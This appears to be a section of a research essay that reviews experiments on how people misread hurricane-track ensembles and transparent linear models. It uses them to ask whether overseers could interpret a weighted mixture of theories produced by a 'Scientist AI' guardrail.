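Some people deliberately consider whether a track crosses the rig. Padilla had 20 students think aloud while they rated maps with nine tracks, and in about a third of the trials they mentioned a track crossing the rig as a reason for their rating. Seventeen of the students said they wanted more information about how to read the forecast.

Padilla therefore made two instructional videos and showed each to 40 students. The shorter one explained how forecasters generate the tracks, that the centre of the ensemble is the most likely path, and that the map shows only some of the possibilities. The longer one, at about three minutes, also warned viewers not to overreact to a track that crosses the rig and gave them practice questions.

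A crossing track raised damage ratings by 1.71 points among students who had seen no video, 0.96 among those who had seen the shorter video, and 0.66 among those who had seen the longer one. The students without a video came from the earlier experiment, so Padilla had not assigned people to all three groups at random. *The powerful influence of marks* (2020), the journal version of this work, also reports that instructions reduced the effect but did not eliminate it.

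The students' answers to a direct question improved more than their ratings. After the longer video, 90 per cent correctly rejected the claim that a place on a track is more likely to be hit than a place off the tracks that is equally far from the centre. Without a video, 35 per cent did. Yet students who watched the longer video still gave higher ratings when a track crossed the rig.

Explaining the cone has had similar results. Padilla describes a 2018 study in which Boone, Gunalp and Hegarty told people how forecasters produce it. The explanation reduced people's misconceptions but did not consistently change their decisions. Someone can know the right principle and still fail to apply it, so a test of whether people understand a mixture should ask them to judge particular cases. *Multiple Hazard Uncertainty Visualization Challenges and Paths Forward*, a review, concludes that every available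 way of showing a hurricane's path causes some misunderstanding.

### Predicting a model's output

The hurricane experiments measured how people read forecasts, not whether they could predict them. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people could predict a model's output, in four experiments with 3,800 participants. In the first, 1,250 people in the United States estimated the prices of New York apartments, most of them with the help of a linear model. The model multiplied each feature, such as floor area, by a fixed number and added up the results.

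Some participants had a model with two features and others had one with eight. In each case, some could see the numbers the model used and others saw only its predictions. A fifth group had no model. The two models gave the same rounded prediction for every apartment, so any difference in people's answers had to come from how the model was presented.

After ten practice apartments, participants saw twelve new ones. For each, they guessed the model's prediction, saw the actual prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. People who could see the workings of the two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box followed that model's, although the model was more accurate than the participants.

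Seeing the model's workings also made people worse at catching its mistakes. The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them too high. People who could see how it worked corrected these prices less than people who could not. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra detail had distracted people from the odd layouts. When a later experiment added a note pointing out that the apartments were unusual, the difference essentially disappeared. People who could see the model also corrected its mistakes better in an experiment where they made their own estimate before seeing it.

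The participants who could see all eight features and their numbers are the most like someone reading a mixture. Each number had a plain meaning, and a participant with a calculator could have worked out every prediction exactly. Yet in an unplanned analysis by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, this group was the worst at guessing the model's predictions, worse even than people who saw no numbers. Seeing eight readable parts apparently made the predictions harder to guess. A surrogate summary made of ten curves could have the same problem, even if it matched the mixture perfectly.

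### From tracks to theories

Hurricane tracks are easier to take in together than theories are. They share a map, so a viewer can see where they are dense, and Witt and Clegg note that people are good at judging the average and spread of a group of objects at a glance. Equations with one input can similarly share a graph, and overlaying evolutionary trees gives some of the same benefit. Theories written in words cannot be overlaid, so a reader has to read them one at a time and remember what each implies.

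The tracks in these experiments also did not offer rival explanations. Padilla and colleagues' ensembles came from one model run repeatedly with small changes in the storm's speed and direction, and every track counted equally. Theories in a posterior can disagree about why something happens, and their weights can differ by a factor of a thousand. The students usually judged one quantity at one or two places, whereas someone checking a Scientist AI would face many kinds of questions. Most participants in these studies were students with little experience of hurricanes, so experts might do better, although the students who watched Padilla's videos still made the mistake she had warned them about.

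Readers of many theories seem likely to overreact to a single one, as people do with hurricane tracks. An engineer who reads twenty theories about a new compound may focus on the one that describes pipes like hers, even if its weight is 0.02. Printing the weight beside each theory might help, since the tracks had no weights beside them. For a guardrail, though, the mistake people make with the cone, treating everything outside it as safe, is more dangerous. It could let a poisonous compound through, while giving too much weight to an unlikely warning could block a useful one.

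None of these experiments gave people a set of competing theories with weights and asked them to predict the average. The TimberTrek and PoE-World papers don't report such a test either, so this evidence about whether people can understand a posterior over theories is indirect. A direct test could give one group the top theory, another a weighted sample of theories, and a third a surrogate summary, then ask all three to predict the mixture's answers to new questions. Some questions should be ones where a theory with little weight determines the answer, because people who do well on ordinary questions might still get those wrong.
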